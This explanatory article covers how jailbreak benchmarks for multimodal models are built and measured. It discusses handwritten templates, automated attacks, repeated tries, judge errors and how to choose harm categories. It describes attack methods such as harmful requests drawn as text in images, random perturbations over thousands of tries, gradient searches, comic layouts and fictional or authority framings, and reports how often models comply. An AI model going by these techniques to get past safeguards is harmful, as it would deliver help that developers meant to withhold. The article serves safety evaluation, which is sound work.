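# Handwritten templates and automated attacks in jailbreak tests of multimodal models

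## What a jailbreak benchmark is and the two ways to fill it

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how often this happens. Testers send a model a list of harmful requests in disguised form and measure the percentage of replies that give real help. They can disguise the requests in two ways, and the choice affects what that percentage means. They can write templates by hand, which are fixed wordings or image layouts that any request fits into, or they can run a program that searches for inputs that work, often against one particular model.

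The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and works through ordinary queries. Planting instructions in a web page that a model later reads counts as indirect prompt injection, a separate category.

### How a model reads a picture

A multimodal model takes images (sometimes audio or video) together with text and answers in text. In most such models, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a small connector network converts those vectors into the format a language model uses, and the language model writes the answer.

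The encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14, which makes 256 patches per image. Qwen3-VL, a family of openly available models, also compresses the visual features by using a connector to merge each two-by-two block into a single "visual token", a vector of the same size as those the language model uses internally (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Each word or piece of a word also reaches the language model as a token with its own vector. In the preceding Qwen2.5-VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors go into the language model's context like any other token, and the model attends to both image and text tokens as it writes.

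The Qwen team built Qwen3-VL on an existing text model. They first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens. Later stages added longer documents and videos.

Brown and colleagues note that the makers of Kimi K3, by contrast, trained its vision encoder from scratch alongside the language model, and that some recent models have no separate encoder. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a wider shift from joining already trained parts towards training on images and text from the start.

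### Why refusals learned from text may not cover images

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests mostly with text examples. If they then attach a vision encoder, the language model receives vectors unlike any in that training. A picture of a forbidden activity may fail to trigger a refusal even if it means the same as a sentence that would.

Early evidence for this explanation came from the models' internal vectors. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared the vectors that a text and an image of the same meaning produce, and found them poorly aligned, especially in the layers that trigger refusal. Adding the text's vectors to the image's made the models markedly safer on harmful images. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the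 distance between image and text vectors in a handful of open models, all from before 2025, and found a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers. That is few models for a correlation. They also found that training that narrowed the gap cut unsafe answers by up to 16.3%, which is better evidence than the correlation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied ten newer models, four of which were released as multimodal from the start. To isolate the effect of the image, they paired each one with the same neutral question, asking for the steps of the activity shown. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for pictures of harmful activities and from 61% to 100% for images that contained the harmful request as drawn text. They conclude that refusal depends mainly on words, and that a model that can read the text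 in an image applies what it learned from typed text.

A search for individual neurons that drive refusal found between 48 and 130 per model for text, and disabling these lowered refusal of openly harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average. The same search with images found between zero and nine, and disabling those had little consistent effect on new images. The four natively multimodal models showed the same pattern, so the newer way of building models has not removed the difference. The factorial tests are limited in that they used only requests that models reliably refuse as plain text.

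Moving a request into an image does not always make an attack stronger. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the same instructions as typed text and as text drawn inside an image. Typed instructions succeeded 50.70% of the time and drawn ones 40.59%. Misreading explains little of the gap, since leaving out the replies that misunderstood the input gives 50.89% and 42.34%. Adding a blank image raised success by only 2.19 points over no image, although Yang and colleagues had warned that even a blank image could lead models to give harmful answers. Pictures with a relevant meaning, such as an authorisation document, raised success by 8 to 13 points.

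The models behind these averages differ widely. Switching the carrier moved the success rate by 50.5 points for the open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of images on each model.

### The parts of a benchmark

A harmless stand-in shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about folding paper aeroplanes.

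A *base request* is the question before any disguise, such as "Explain how to fold a paper aeroplane." A real benchmark has a few hundred base requests, all harmful. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes 200 from HarmBench, an existing collection, while MMJailBench has 272 across nine domains such as cyber abuse, economic harm and privacy.

The *attack* turns the base request into the input the model sees. It might place the aeroplane question inside a short story, or draw it as text in a picture and add a bland typed question. The *target model*, whose safety the tester wants to measure, receives this input and replies. Success rates vary widely between targets. On identical MMJailBench inputs, the average ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V.

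Next, a *judge* decides whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. The attack succeeds if the reply gives usable instructions for folding a paper aeroplane, and fails if the model refuses or only describes the history of paper aeroplanes. In MMJailBench the judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the targets. It scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

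The measured success rate of an attack can vary widely with the judge. Weng and colleagues used two judges to assess FigStep, an attack that draws the request as text in an image, on six open models from before 2025. The average success rate was 51.7% with GPT-4 as the judge and 25.1% with a classifier from HarmBench.

The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of base requests for which the judge finds that the attack succeeded:

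ASR = successful base requests / all base requests

If 50 of 200 requests succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. Some benchmarks divide by something other than the number of requests. MMJailBench combines each request with six wordings, five kinds of picture and two carriers, so every request appears in 60 versions and each model receives 16,320 inputs. Its ASR is the share of replies that the judge scores as harmful, which differs from the share of requests that were answered in at least one version.

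### From template to search

A *template* is a fixed, human-written wording or image layout with a slot for the base request. MMJailBench has six wording templates, including an academic analysis, a fictional story and a piece of code. The aeroplane question goes into the slot, and the rest of the template stays the same for the next question.

An *automated attack* is a program that searches for an input that makes a model comply. It tries an input, measures how close the model came to complying, changes the input and tries again. It stops when it succeeds or has used up its query budget, the number of calls it may make to the target model for each base request.

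Published attacks do not fit neatly into these two categories. Weng and colleagues distinguish attacks that generate a new image carrying the harmful content from those that optimise small changes to an image. They place HADES among the attacks that generate images, although it also refines its image prompts over several rounds and includes an optimised perturbation. It is more useful to place attacks on a range, on which four points come up often.

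The methods range from fixed templates to automated searches. A fixed template gives every model the same input for the same request. In a slightly more automated method, a person fixes the structure and a model fills in the details. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a text attack of this type, in which templates have placeholders and a rewriting step produces many variants of each. MM-SafetyBench does something similar with pictures, using an image generator to draw a scene that suits each request. The aeroplane question might come with a picture of a classroom in one run and of a park in the next. Because the target model's replies don't affect the result, this is still closer to a template than to a search, in which the program tries variants on a model and keeps the ones that work.

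The program can go further and run a new search on every target. AttackVLM, one of the attacks in MMJ-Bench, sends the target many queries to estimate which changes to the image would help the attack. This comes closer to what a determined attacker could do to that model, but it makes results harder to compare, because two models tested this way have faced different inputs.

A tester can run the search once, save the inputs it finds and send them to other models. Weng and colleagues did this with an attack called VisualAdv, optimising images against MiniGPT-4, the *source model*, and then using them on the other targets. When MiniGPT-4 was the target, they optimised against InstructBLIP instead. Success on a model other than the source is called *transfer*.

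Saved attacks are as fixed as handwritten templates. Once a tester publishes the images as an unchanging list, they form a *frozen test set*. The search made them effective against the source model, but they do not adapt to later targets.

### What the attacker can see

Automated attacks also differ in the access they need. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including, for a generative model, its weights (the numbers learned in training). An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how a slight change to each part of the input would alter the output. Images suit this method well because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, while a word can only be replaced by another word.

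In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings and sees only its replies. NIST calls everything between white-box and black-box attacks gray-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Query access also varies, because some services return word probabilities along with the text.

Templates need only black-box access, and so do searches guided by the model's replies. A gradient search needs white-box access, at least to the source model. Outsiders therefore can't run one on a closed commercial model, but they can run a search guided by its replies or reuse attacks developed on an open model, to the extent that those attacks transfer. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind. The main reason it gives for studying white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

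### Origins in 2023

Attackers used both methods on text-only models before multimodal ones, writing templates by hand and generating strings of characters automatically. Weng and colleagues trace the main image versions to 2023. Gong and colleagues drew harmful requests as text on a blank image (FigStep), and Liu and colleagues combined drawn keywords with generated pictures related to the request (MM-SafetyBench). In the same year, Bailey and colleagues optimised an image so that a model's output would match a behaviour they had chosen.

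### Three questions for any result

A set of handwritten templates covers only the disguises its writers thought of. In MMJailBench, the gap between the most and least successful wordings was more than 40 percentage points. An automated search can find inputs that nobody would have written, but only the kinds its method can produce.

It also matters whether someone else can repeat the measurement. Anyone can send a fixed input again, though the model behind a commercial service may have changed. Running a search again may produce a different input even if the model hasn't changed.

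If a saved attack doesn't transfer to a new model, the tester learns only that this input fails there. A new search against that model might still succeed.

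## Deciding what the success rate means and how responses are judged

An attack success rate is measured with one list of requests, one attack method and one judge, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether one model is safer than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when a success rate can support such a conclusion. Their examples are text jailbreaks, but their argument doesn't depend on the kind of input.

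### What a success rate estimates

Their starting point is the medical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug survive for three years, doctors treat that figure as an estimate of the survival rate among everyone who might take the drug. A success rate is also an estimate, of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds on a certain kind of request. Three choices determine that probability:

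- the distribution of goals, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the base requests stand for
- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access, the number of tries, and whether the attacker developed the attack on the target model or on another one
- the criterion of success, meaning the kinds of response that count as harmful

In practice, researchers approximate the distribution of goals with a list of base requests and the criterion with a judge, and either approximation can be poor.

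Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity). A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients would not fix this.

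A poor list of requests can make the success rate misleading even before an attack is applied. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 text requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded without any disguise, depending on the model. Some were innocuous, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven borderline and two allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

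Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a benchmark's privacy requests are mild and its malware requests are blunt, the success rate may be higher for privacy only because of the wording. The comparison makes sense if the requests match what people ask a deployed system, because the rates then describe how often each kind of harmful answer occurs in use.

### One try or the best of many

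Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Suppose an attack on some request has a probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Small chances grow quickly under this formula:

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
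|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critique. Huang and colleagues compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on a chat version of Llama 2, a text model from 2023. GCG uses a gradient search to find a string of characters to add to the request, while Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings with eight responses each, 392 in all. A separate scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge also classified that response as harmful. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request but submitted only one response to the judge, at the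 end.

Huang and colleagues concluded that their method, Generation Exploitation, was more effective than GCG, with a success rate of 0.89 compared with 0.31. However, the 0.89 is in effect the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 is the chance that a single response is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 inputs from its 500 steps had worked.

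A single-try success rate also does not determine the rate over many tries, which depends on how the chances of success are spread across requests. Two models might each answer 10% of requests on a single try, but Model A has a 10% chance of answering any request on each try, while Model B always answers the same tenth of requests and never answers the rest. After 50 tries at every request, Model A will have answered about 99.5% of them at least once, and Model B will still have answered only 10%.

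Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they repeated Huang's experiment with 49 responses per setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-try rate stayed around 0.2 for nearly all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and 49 tries made at least one success on those requests more likely.

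They then tested plain requests with no disguise, sending the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat model 50 times each at high temperature. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The best method scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and the mild requests in the list raise any method's score. Even so, anyone who claims that a disguise works should first show that it beats asking plainly the same number of times.

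When testers compare handwritten templates with automated attacks, a template often gets one try per request, while a search may get hundreds. If the search scores higher, the gap may come partly from the extra tries and partly from better inputs. Testers can separate the two by sending the template, and the plain request, as many times as the search queried the model. They should also report how many responses the judge could have counted as a success, since this may be much smaller than the number of search steps. In Huang's comparison, GCG ran for 500 steps, but only one response could have counted as a success.

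Template sets can also get several tries at each request. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, put harmful requests into five three-panel comic layouts and asked models to complete the story. On GPT-5, the weakest layout succeeded 2.0% of the time and the strongest 19.0%, with an average of 9.1% across the five. At least one layout worked for 31.5% of the requests. Any of these figures could be reported as the main success rate, even though they all come from the same responses. The figure for the strongest layout needs particular care because some of the top layout's lead is due to luck. A tester can remove that advantage by choosing the layout on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

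### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repeated tries on text, images and audio. Their program sends the same request over and over with random changes to its form, such as odd capital letters in typed text, new fonts and colours in an image, or a different pitch in a recording. It makes no use of earlier replies except to stop when one looks harmful, so it is about as simple as an automated attack can be. All the target models date from before 2025, which makes the rates themselves history. For 159 requests, they were:

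| Target model | Typed text, 10,000 tries | Text in an image, 7,200 tries | Speech, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

On a single try with unaltered text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. With 100 altered tries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41%. Accurate tests would therefore make this model look almost perfectly safe or badly broken, depending on whether the tester made one try or 10,000.

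Attacks drawn in images consistently succeeded less often than typed ones. With 7,200 tries each, GPT-4o answered 87% of the typed requests and 56% of those drawn in images. MMJailBench also found that typed instructions succeed more often than drawn ones.

Most of the success came from the random changes. Over 500 tries on typed requests, they raised the success rate at least 3.5-fold compared with resampling the unchanged request. On images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answer in 500 tries of the unchanged version. Resampling alone was therefore much weaker here than on Llama 2 at high temperature. It is still an easy check to run, but how well it works depends on the model and its settings.

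Hughes and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict the success rate for large numbers of tries. They found that it roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = c × k^(−b)

where k is the number of tries and c and b are constants fitted to each model. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries would raise a rate of 25% to 50%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to about 71%. From the first 1,000 tries they predicted the rates at 7,200 or 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, although they tended to predict too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

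*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Requests differ in how likely they are to succeed, and averaging over them can produce a curve that looks like a power law. Later researchers had reported faster growth at very large numbers of tries, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the datasets. A tester can reasonably use the fitted curve to plan a somewhat larger run, but it does not replace measuring the success rate at the number of tries that matters.

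Inputs that had succeeded once produced harmful answers only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. A tester who saved such inputs and sent each one once would therefore get a success rate far below that of the original search, even on the same model.

### How judging errors change the rate

A judge can flag a harmless response as harmful (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it flags.

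Let a be the true success rate with one response per request. Out of all responses, a share a is harmful, and the judge flags TPR × a. The remaining 1 − a is harmless, and the judge flags FPR × (1 − a). The expected measured rate is the sum:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, a false-positive rate of 2% gives a measured success rate of 9.0% + 1.8% = 10.8%, which is close to the true rate. A false-positive rate of 10% gives 9.0% + 9.0% = 18.0%, and half of the reported successes are false. False positives inflate the measured rate most for safe models because more of their responses are harmless and can be misjudged.

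If the error rates are known, a tester can turn the formula round:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second judge, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true rate. The correction works poorly if TPR and FPR are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies errors in the estimates.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge is used on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe.

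Real judges differ in this way. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified a particular style of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another of their tests on models from before 2025, a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the ranking.

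False positives inflate the success rate much more when an attack gets repeated tries. Suppose a model never answers a certain request, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals as successes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. If a model would actually answer 10% of requests within 50 tries and never answer the rest, the measured rate would be about 46%, even if the judge caught every real success. A single-try template test with this judge would be off by at most one percentage point.

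In practice, a judge's errors are not fully independent. A judge may misclassify one style of refusal every time and another style never, in which case extra tries add fewer false successes than the formula predicts. Some searches add more than it predicts. *GCG-REINFORCE*, a variant of GCG, uses the judge's score to choose the next input, so it can drift towards responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

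The same doubt applies to the 83% for plain resampling on Llama 2, since a classifier judged 50 responses to each request. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of the problem by reading every response that their judge flagged. Many false positives merely repeated the request, contained too little detail or tried to decode the scrambled text. But their program stopped working on a request once the judge flagged a response, so it never looked for a real success after a false positive. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high numbers of tries. False positives can therefore make an uncorrected success rate too high, and removing them afterwards can leave the rate too low.

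### How reliable judges are

Judging a multimodal response is harder when the harm depends on the picture. A question such as "Should I do this?" is harmless or dangerous depending on what the picture shows. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, translated a set of such questions and had two native speakers rate the responses of five models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.81 for text-only versions of the questions and 0.68 for the versions with images. If people agree less about multimodal responses, the "true" rate that testers check a judge against is less certain.

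Noe and colleagues then tested GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash as judges, varying whether they saw the image and whether they saw a reference answer written by people. The reference answer brought their verdicts closer to the human ones, but the judges still had limited success in finding unsafe responses, which makes a target model look safer than it is.

Their raters also recorded whether each model had understood the image. InternVL3, one of the open models, failed to do so in 22.5% of cases. A response can be harmless because the model misidentified the object in the picture, and a model that recognized the object might have given a dangerous answer. A multimodal test needs to count these failures separately so that poor image recognition isn't mistaken for safety.

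The judge did better in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026). Three people labelled 375 responses with the text and image in view, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the majority on 91.7% of them. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of the safe responses and missed 7.9% of the unsafe ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the judge flagged 233 responses as unsafe, close to the 240 that people had found.

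The judge's errors cancelled out because almost two thirds of the responses were unsafe. If the judge made errors at the same rates on a model with a true success rate of 10%, the formula gives a measured rate of 17.2%. A judge that agrees with people more than 90% of the time can therefore still produce a measured rate nearly twice the true one when the model is fairly safe.

Tan and colleagues had people label 2,869 responses to their comics and to other attacks, and compared the labels with the majority vote of three automated judges. For harmful requests, the vote wrongly flagged 10.0% of the harmless responses and missed 18.3% of the harmful ones. With these error rates, the measured success rate is too high when the true rate is below about 35% and too low when it is above that, so the vote would make safe and unsafe models look more alike than they are.

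The vote did much worse on harmless requests about sensitive topics. People found 45 of the 1,435 responses harmful, while the automated judges flagged 352. The reported error rates imply that only 26 of those flags were right. Benchmarks include these requests to check whether a model refuses too much, and automated judges are a poor way to find harmful answers to them.

The most pessimistic results about automated judges come from text jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five attack methods, including Best-of-N and GCG. An automated judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. Four other safety judges did little better than guessing, on average, on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

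In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate. But when each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed, Best-of-N had the lowest. Voting among judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

These figures describe how judges perform on the hardest responses, because the labelled set excludes everything the initial judge had passed as safe, which would include most plain refusals. The figures show that a flag is weak evidence of harm under these attacks. They don't measure how often a judge errs across all the responses in a benchmark, or how many harmful responses it misses. They also cast little doubt on the published Best-of-N rates, since Hughes and colleagues had checked the flagged responses by hand.

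Another text study, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), found high agreement even on difficult cases. The researchers labelled 80 responses from pairs of prompts and models on which their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had reached different verdicts, and they agreed with it 91% of the time. Newer general-purpose models with careful instructions may be better judges than the specialised classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but 80 responses is a small sample, and the two studies also differ in their attacks and target models.

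Current judges still disagree by more than many models differ in success rate. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a text benchmark of multi-turn conversations, two newly released judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models. A tester therefore can't rely on the accuracy reported for a judge in an earlier paper. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each target model and attack method, which requires people to label a sample of responses from each combination. The sample should include responses the judge did not flag, so that testers can find successful attacks it missed.

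If an attack makes many tries, testers can also count a success only after the judge has flagged several responses to the same request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several for this reason. With a 1% false-positive rate and 50 independent tries, requiring two flagged responses lowers the chance of a false success from 39.5% to 8.9%. However, a request answered harmfully only once no longer counts, so it is better for people to read the flagged responses if there are few enough.

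### Where to draw the line

Many judges give a score, and the tester must choose the lowest score that counts as a success. Suppose a judge rates 100 responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 60 score 1, 15 score 2, 10 score 3, 9 score 4 and 6 score 5. The same responses give a success rate of 25% if the threshold is 3, 15% if it is 4 and 6% if it is 5.

Published thresholds vary. MMJailBench counts scores of 4 and above as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts 3 and above, which includes partial answers with heavy caveats, and its labellers also counted unworkable instructions if the model had tried to comply. Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant information, even if it was incomplete. Noe and colleagues use a scale that runs in the opposite direction, with 1 and 2 for unsafe responses, 3 for safe but useless ones, and 4 and 5 for safe and helpful ones. Their unsafe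 range includes refusals that fail to discourage a person from doing something dangerous.

Raising the threshold on a harmfulness score lowers the false-positive rate but makes the judge miss more harmful responses. The best balance depends on the number of tries. If a stricter threshold cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, the result of a single-try test hardly changes, but the chance of a false success in 50 tries falls from 39.5% to 4.9%. Misses also matter less in a search, because a later try may produce another harmful response to the same request.

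No threshold helps if a judge's scores don't separate harmful responses from harmless ones. A standard check is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For JailJudge, one of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. If a paper publishes the full distribution of scores, readers can apply a different threshold, and with human labels they can check whether any threshold would be good enough.

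### Choosing a quantity to measure

The number of tries, the choice of requests and the judging procedure should depend on what the tester wants to know. Estimating ordinary misuse requires requests and disguises in the proportions people use them, and a single try is a reasonable start because most users won't ask hundreds of times. A determined attacker will keep trying, so the relevant figure is the share of requests the model complies with at least once within a realistic number of tries.

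A test that checks a new version of a model for regressions needs to be sensitive to small changes. Using the same inputs for each version helps, and collecting several responses to each input reduces the effect of chance. Ranking models requires equal conditions for all of them and a judge whose errors do not favour any model.

| Question | Quantity to measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How often does ordinary misuse succeed? | Single-try success rate, averaged over common disguises and weighted by how often people make each kind of request | False positives, which can dominate when the true rate is low |
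| What can a determined attacker get? | Share of requests with at least one real success in k tries, with k set by the attacker's likely budget and the attack adapted to this model | Plain resampling with the same k; human review of claimed successes |
| Has a new version become less safe? | Change in the success rate on identical inputs, averaged over several responses to each | Same settings, judge and threshold; judge accuracy on both versions |
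| Which of several models is safest? | The same quantity for every model, with the same requests, number of tries and rules for adapting the attack | Judge error rates for each model; whether the ranking survives a change of judge or threshold |

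## Writing a set of prompt templates by hand

Two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for handwritten tests of multimodal models. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, with three images for each question, for a total of 5,040 image-text pairs. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) contains 500 questions on 10 topics, and presents each request as text in an image alongside a neutral typed instruction. Newer benchmarks still borrow from both. For example, *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) takes questions from each, so any weakness in the original questions can reappear in current results.

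### Choosing the harm categories

Both teams took their categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. These policies state publicly what each developer wants its model to refuse, so the choice is easy to defend. But they also restrict answers that do little or no harm. Five of the 13 scenarios in MM-SafetyBench are political lobbying, government decisions, legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation. Liu and colleagues counted a political answer as unsafe if it expressed an opinion, and a legal, financial or medical answer as unsafe if it lacked a disclaimer and a risk warning.

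These five scenarios distort the average. Liu and colleagues published a success rate for each scenario on LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023. Averaging them separately for the two kinds of scenario gives:

| Input | Eight clearly harmful scenarios | Five advice and politics scenarios | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question as plain text | 11.4% | 88.4% | 41.0% |
| Generated picture | 16.1% | 92.2% | 45.4% |
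| Key phrase drawn as text | 55.2% | 97.6% | 71.5% |
| Picture and drawn phrase | 55.6% | 98.6% | 72.1% |

The model answered most of the advice and politics questions even when they were undisguised, so the images could not raise success much on those. Drawing the key phrase appears to raise success by 31 percentage points over all 13 scenarios and by 44 points over the eight clearly harmful ones.

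The simplest remedy is to drop the doubtful categories. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) used only eight of the 13 scenarios because even text-only models did badly on the rest, and *Scenes as an Attack Surface* keeps only the eight clearly harmful ones.

Policies can also leave out real risks. For *SafeBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked ten language models to describe the most threatening uses and combined the replies with published policies to get 23 categories. This widens the list, though the models may miss some of the same risks. (Gong and colleagues' question set, also called SafeBench, is unrelated.)

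For MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues drew on categories from earlier benchmarks and current policies to define nine domains and 18 narrower scenarios. The violence domain has 48 requests and sexual content has 17, so violence counts almost three times as much in an average over requests. This weighting affects the overall success rate because rates ranged from 26.7% for unlicensed medical and legal advice to 58.8% for abuse of AI agents and automation. A tester should publish the rate for each category and fix the weights before seeing the results.

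Medical and legal advice was among the easiest scenarios to jailbreak in 2023 but is the hardest in Wang and colleagues' tests. Models may have improved, but the criterion for success also changed. Wang and colleagues count a response as a success only if it gives actionable harmful help, so a missing disclaimer is not enough.

### Writing the base requests

A base request should contain only the harmful goal. If it already includes a fictional setting or a claim of authority, the tester can't measure the effect of adding one with a template.

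Most teams ask a language model for candidate questions and then filter them. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions and threw out any that it answered precisely. This removes harmless questions, but also harmful ones that GPT-4 wrongly answers. The remaining questions therefore favour GPT-4 and any model that refuses similar requests.

Ying and colleagues collected 1,000 candidates per category and had language models score each from 1 to 10 for feasibility, harmfulness and applicability. A question about shutting down the power grid by mind control is not feasible. "Should schools ban bullying?" mentions violence but is harmless, and a question about whether it has watched adult films does not apply to a model. The team added the three scores with equal weight and kept the top 100 in each category.

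Adding the scores can rank a harmless question above a harmful one. For example, a harmless question with scores of 10, 3 and 10 totals 23, while a harmful one with 7, 8 and 7 totals 22. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this. People should still read the final list and state what harm a full answer to each request would do. If they can't name any, they should remove the request.

Testers should also send every request without a disguise. Gong and colleagues did this with six open models from 2023. They tried each question five times, judged the responses by hand, and counted a success if any try worked. The models answered 44.8% of the plain questions on average, compared with 82.5% under FigStep. On the version of MiniGPT-4 built on the language model Vicuna-13B, the attack raised success only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because the model already answered most of the plain questions.

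A high rate on one model may mean that its safety training is weak. If several carefully trained models answer a plain request, the problem is more likely the request itself. A low rate can mislead too. CogVLM answered only 8.2% of the plain questions, but Gong and colleagues found that it often failed to understand questions without an image.

### Removing near-duplicates

If two requests differ only in wording, a test that includes both counts one weakness twice and looks larger than it is.

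Wang and colleagues used a small language model to turn each of their requests into a vector, with similar sentences placed close together. They measured the similarity of every pair and read the most similar ones themselves. The 272 requests in the final set form 36,856 pairs, too many to read in full. People still need to review the closest pairs because two requests can share most of their words and ask for different things. Liu and colleagues also removed repeated questions, but some key phrases still came up often in the fraud and privacy scenarios.

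Versions of one request raise the same problem on a larger scale. MMJailBench has 16,320 inputs, but they are 60 versions each of only 272 requests. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 0.4 percentage points if all the inputs were independent, but about 3 points if all versions of a request always succeeded or failed together. The real value lies between these, and testers can estimate it by resampling whole requests instead of single inputs.

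### Writing the templates

A template should change how a request is framed but not what it asks for. The six framings in MMJailBench are an academic analysis, a system role, a fictional story, a piece of code, a structured document to complete, and a discussion that claims a safety purpose. Using all six for every request allows the framings to be compared on the same requests, although some combinations read awkwardly.

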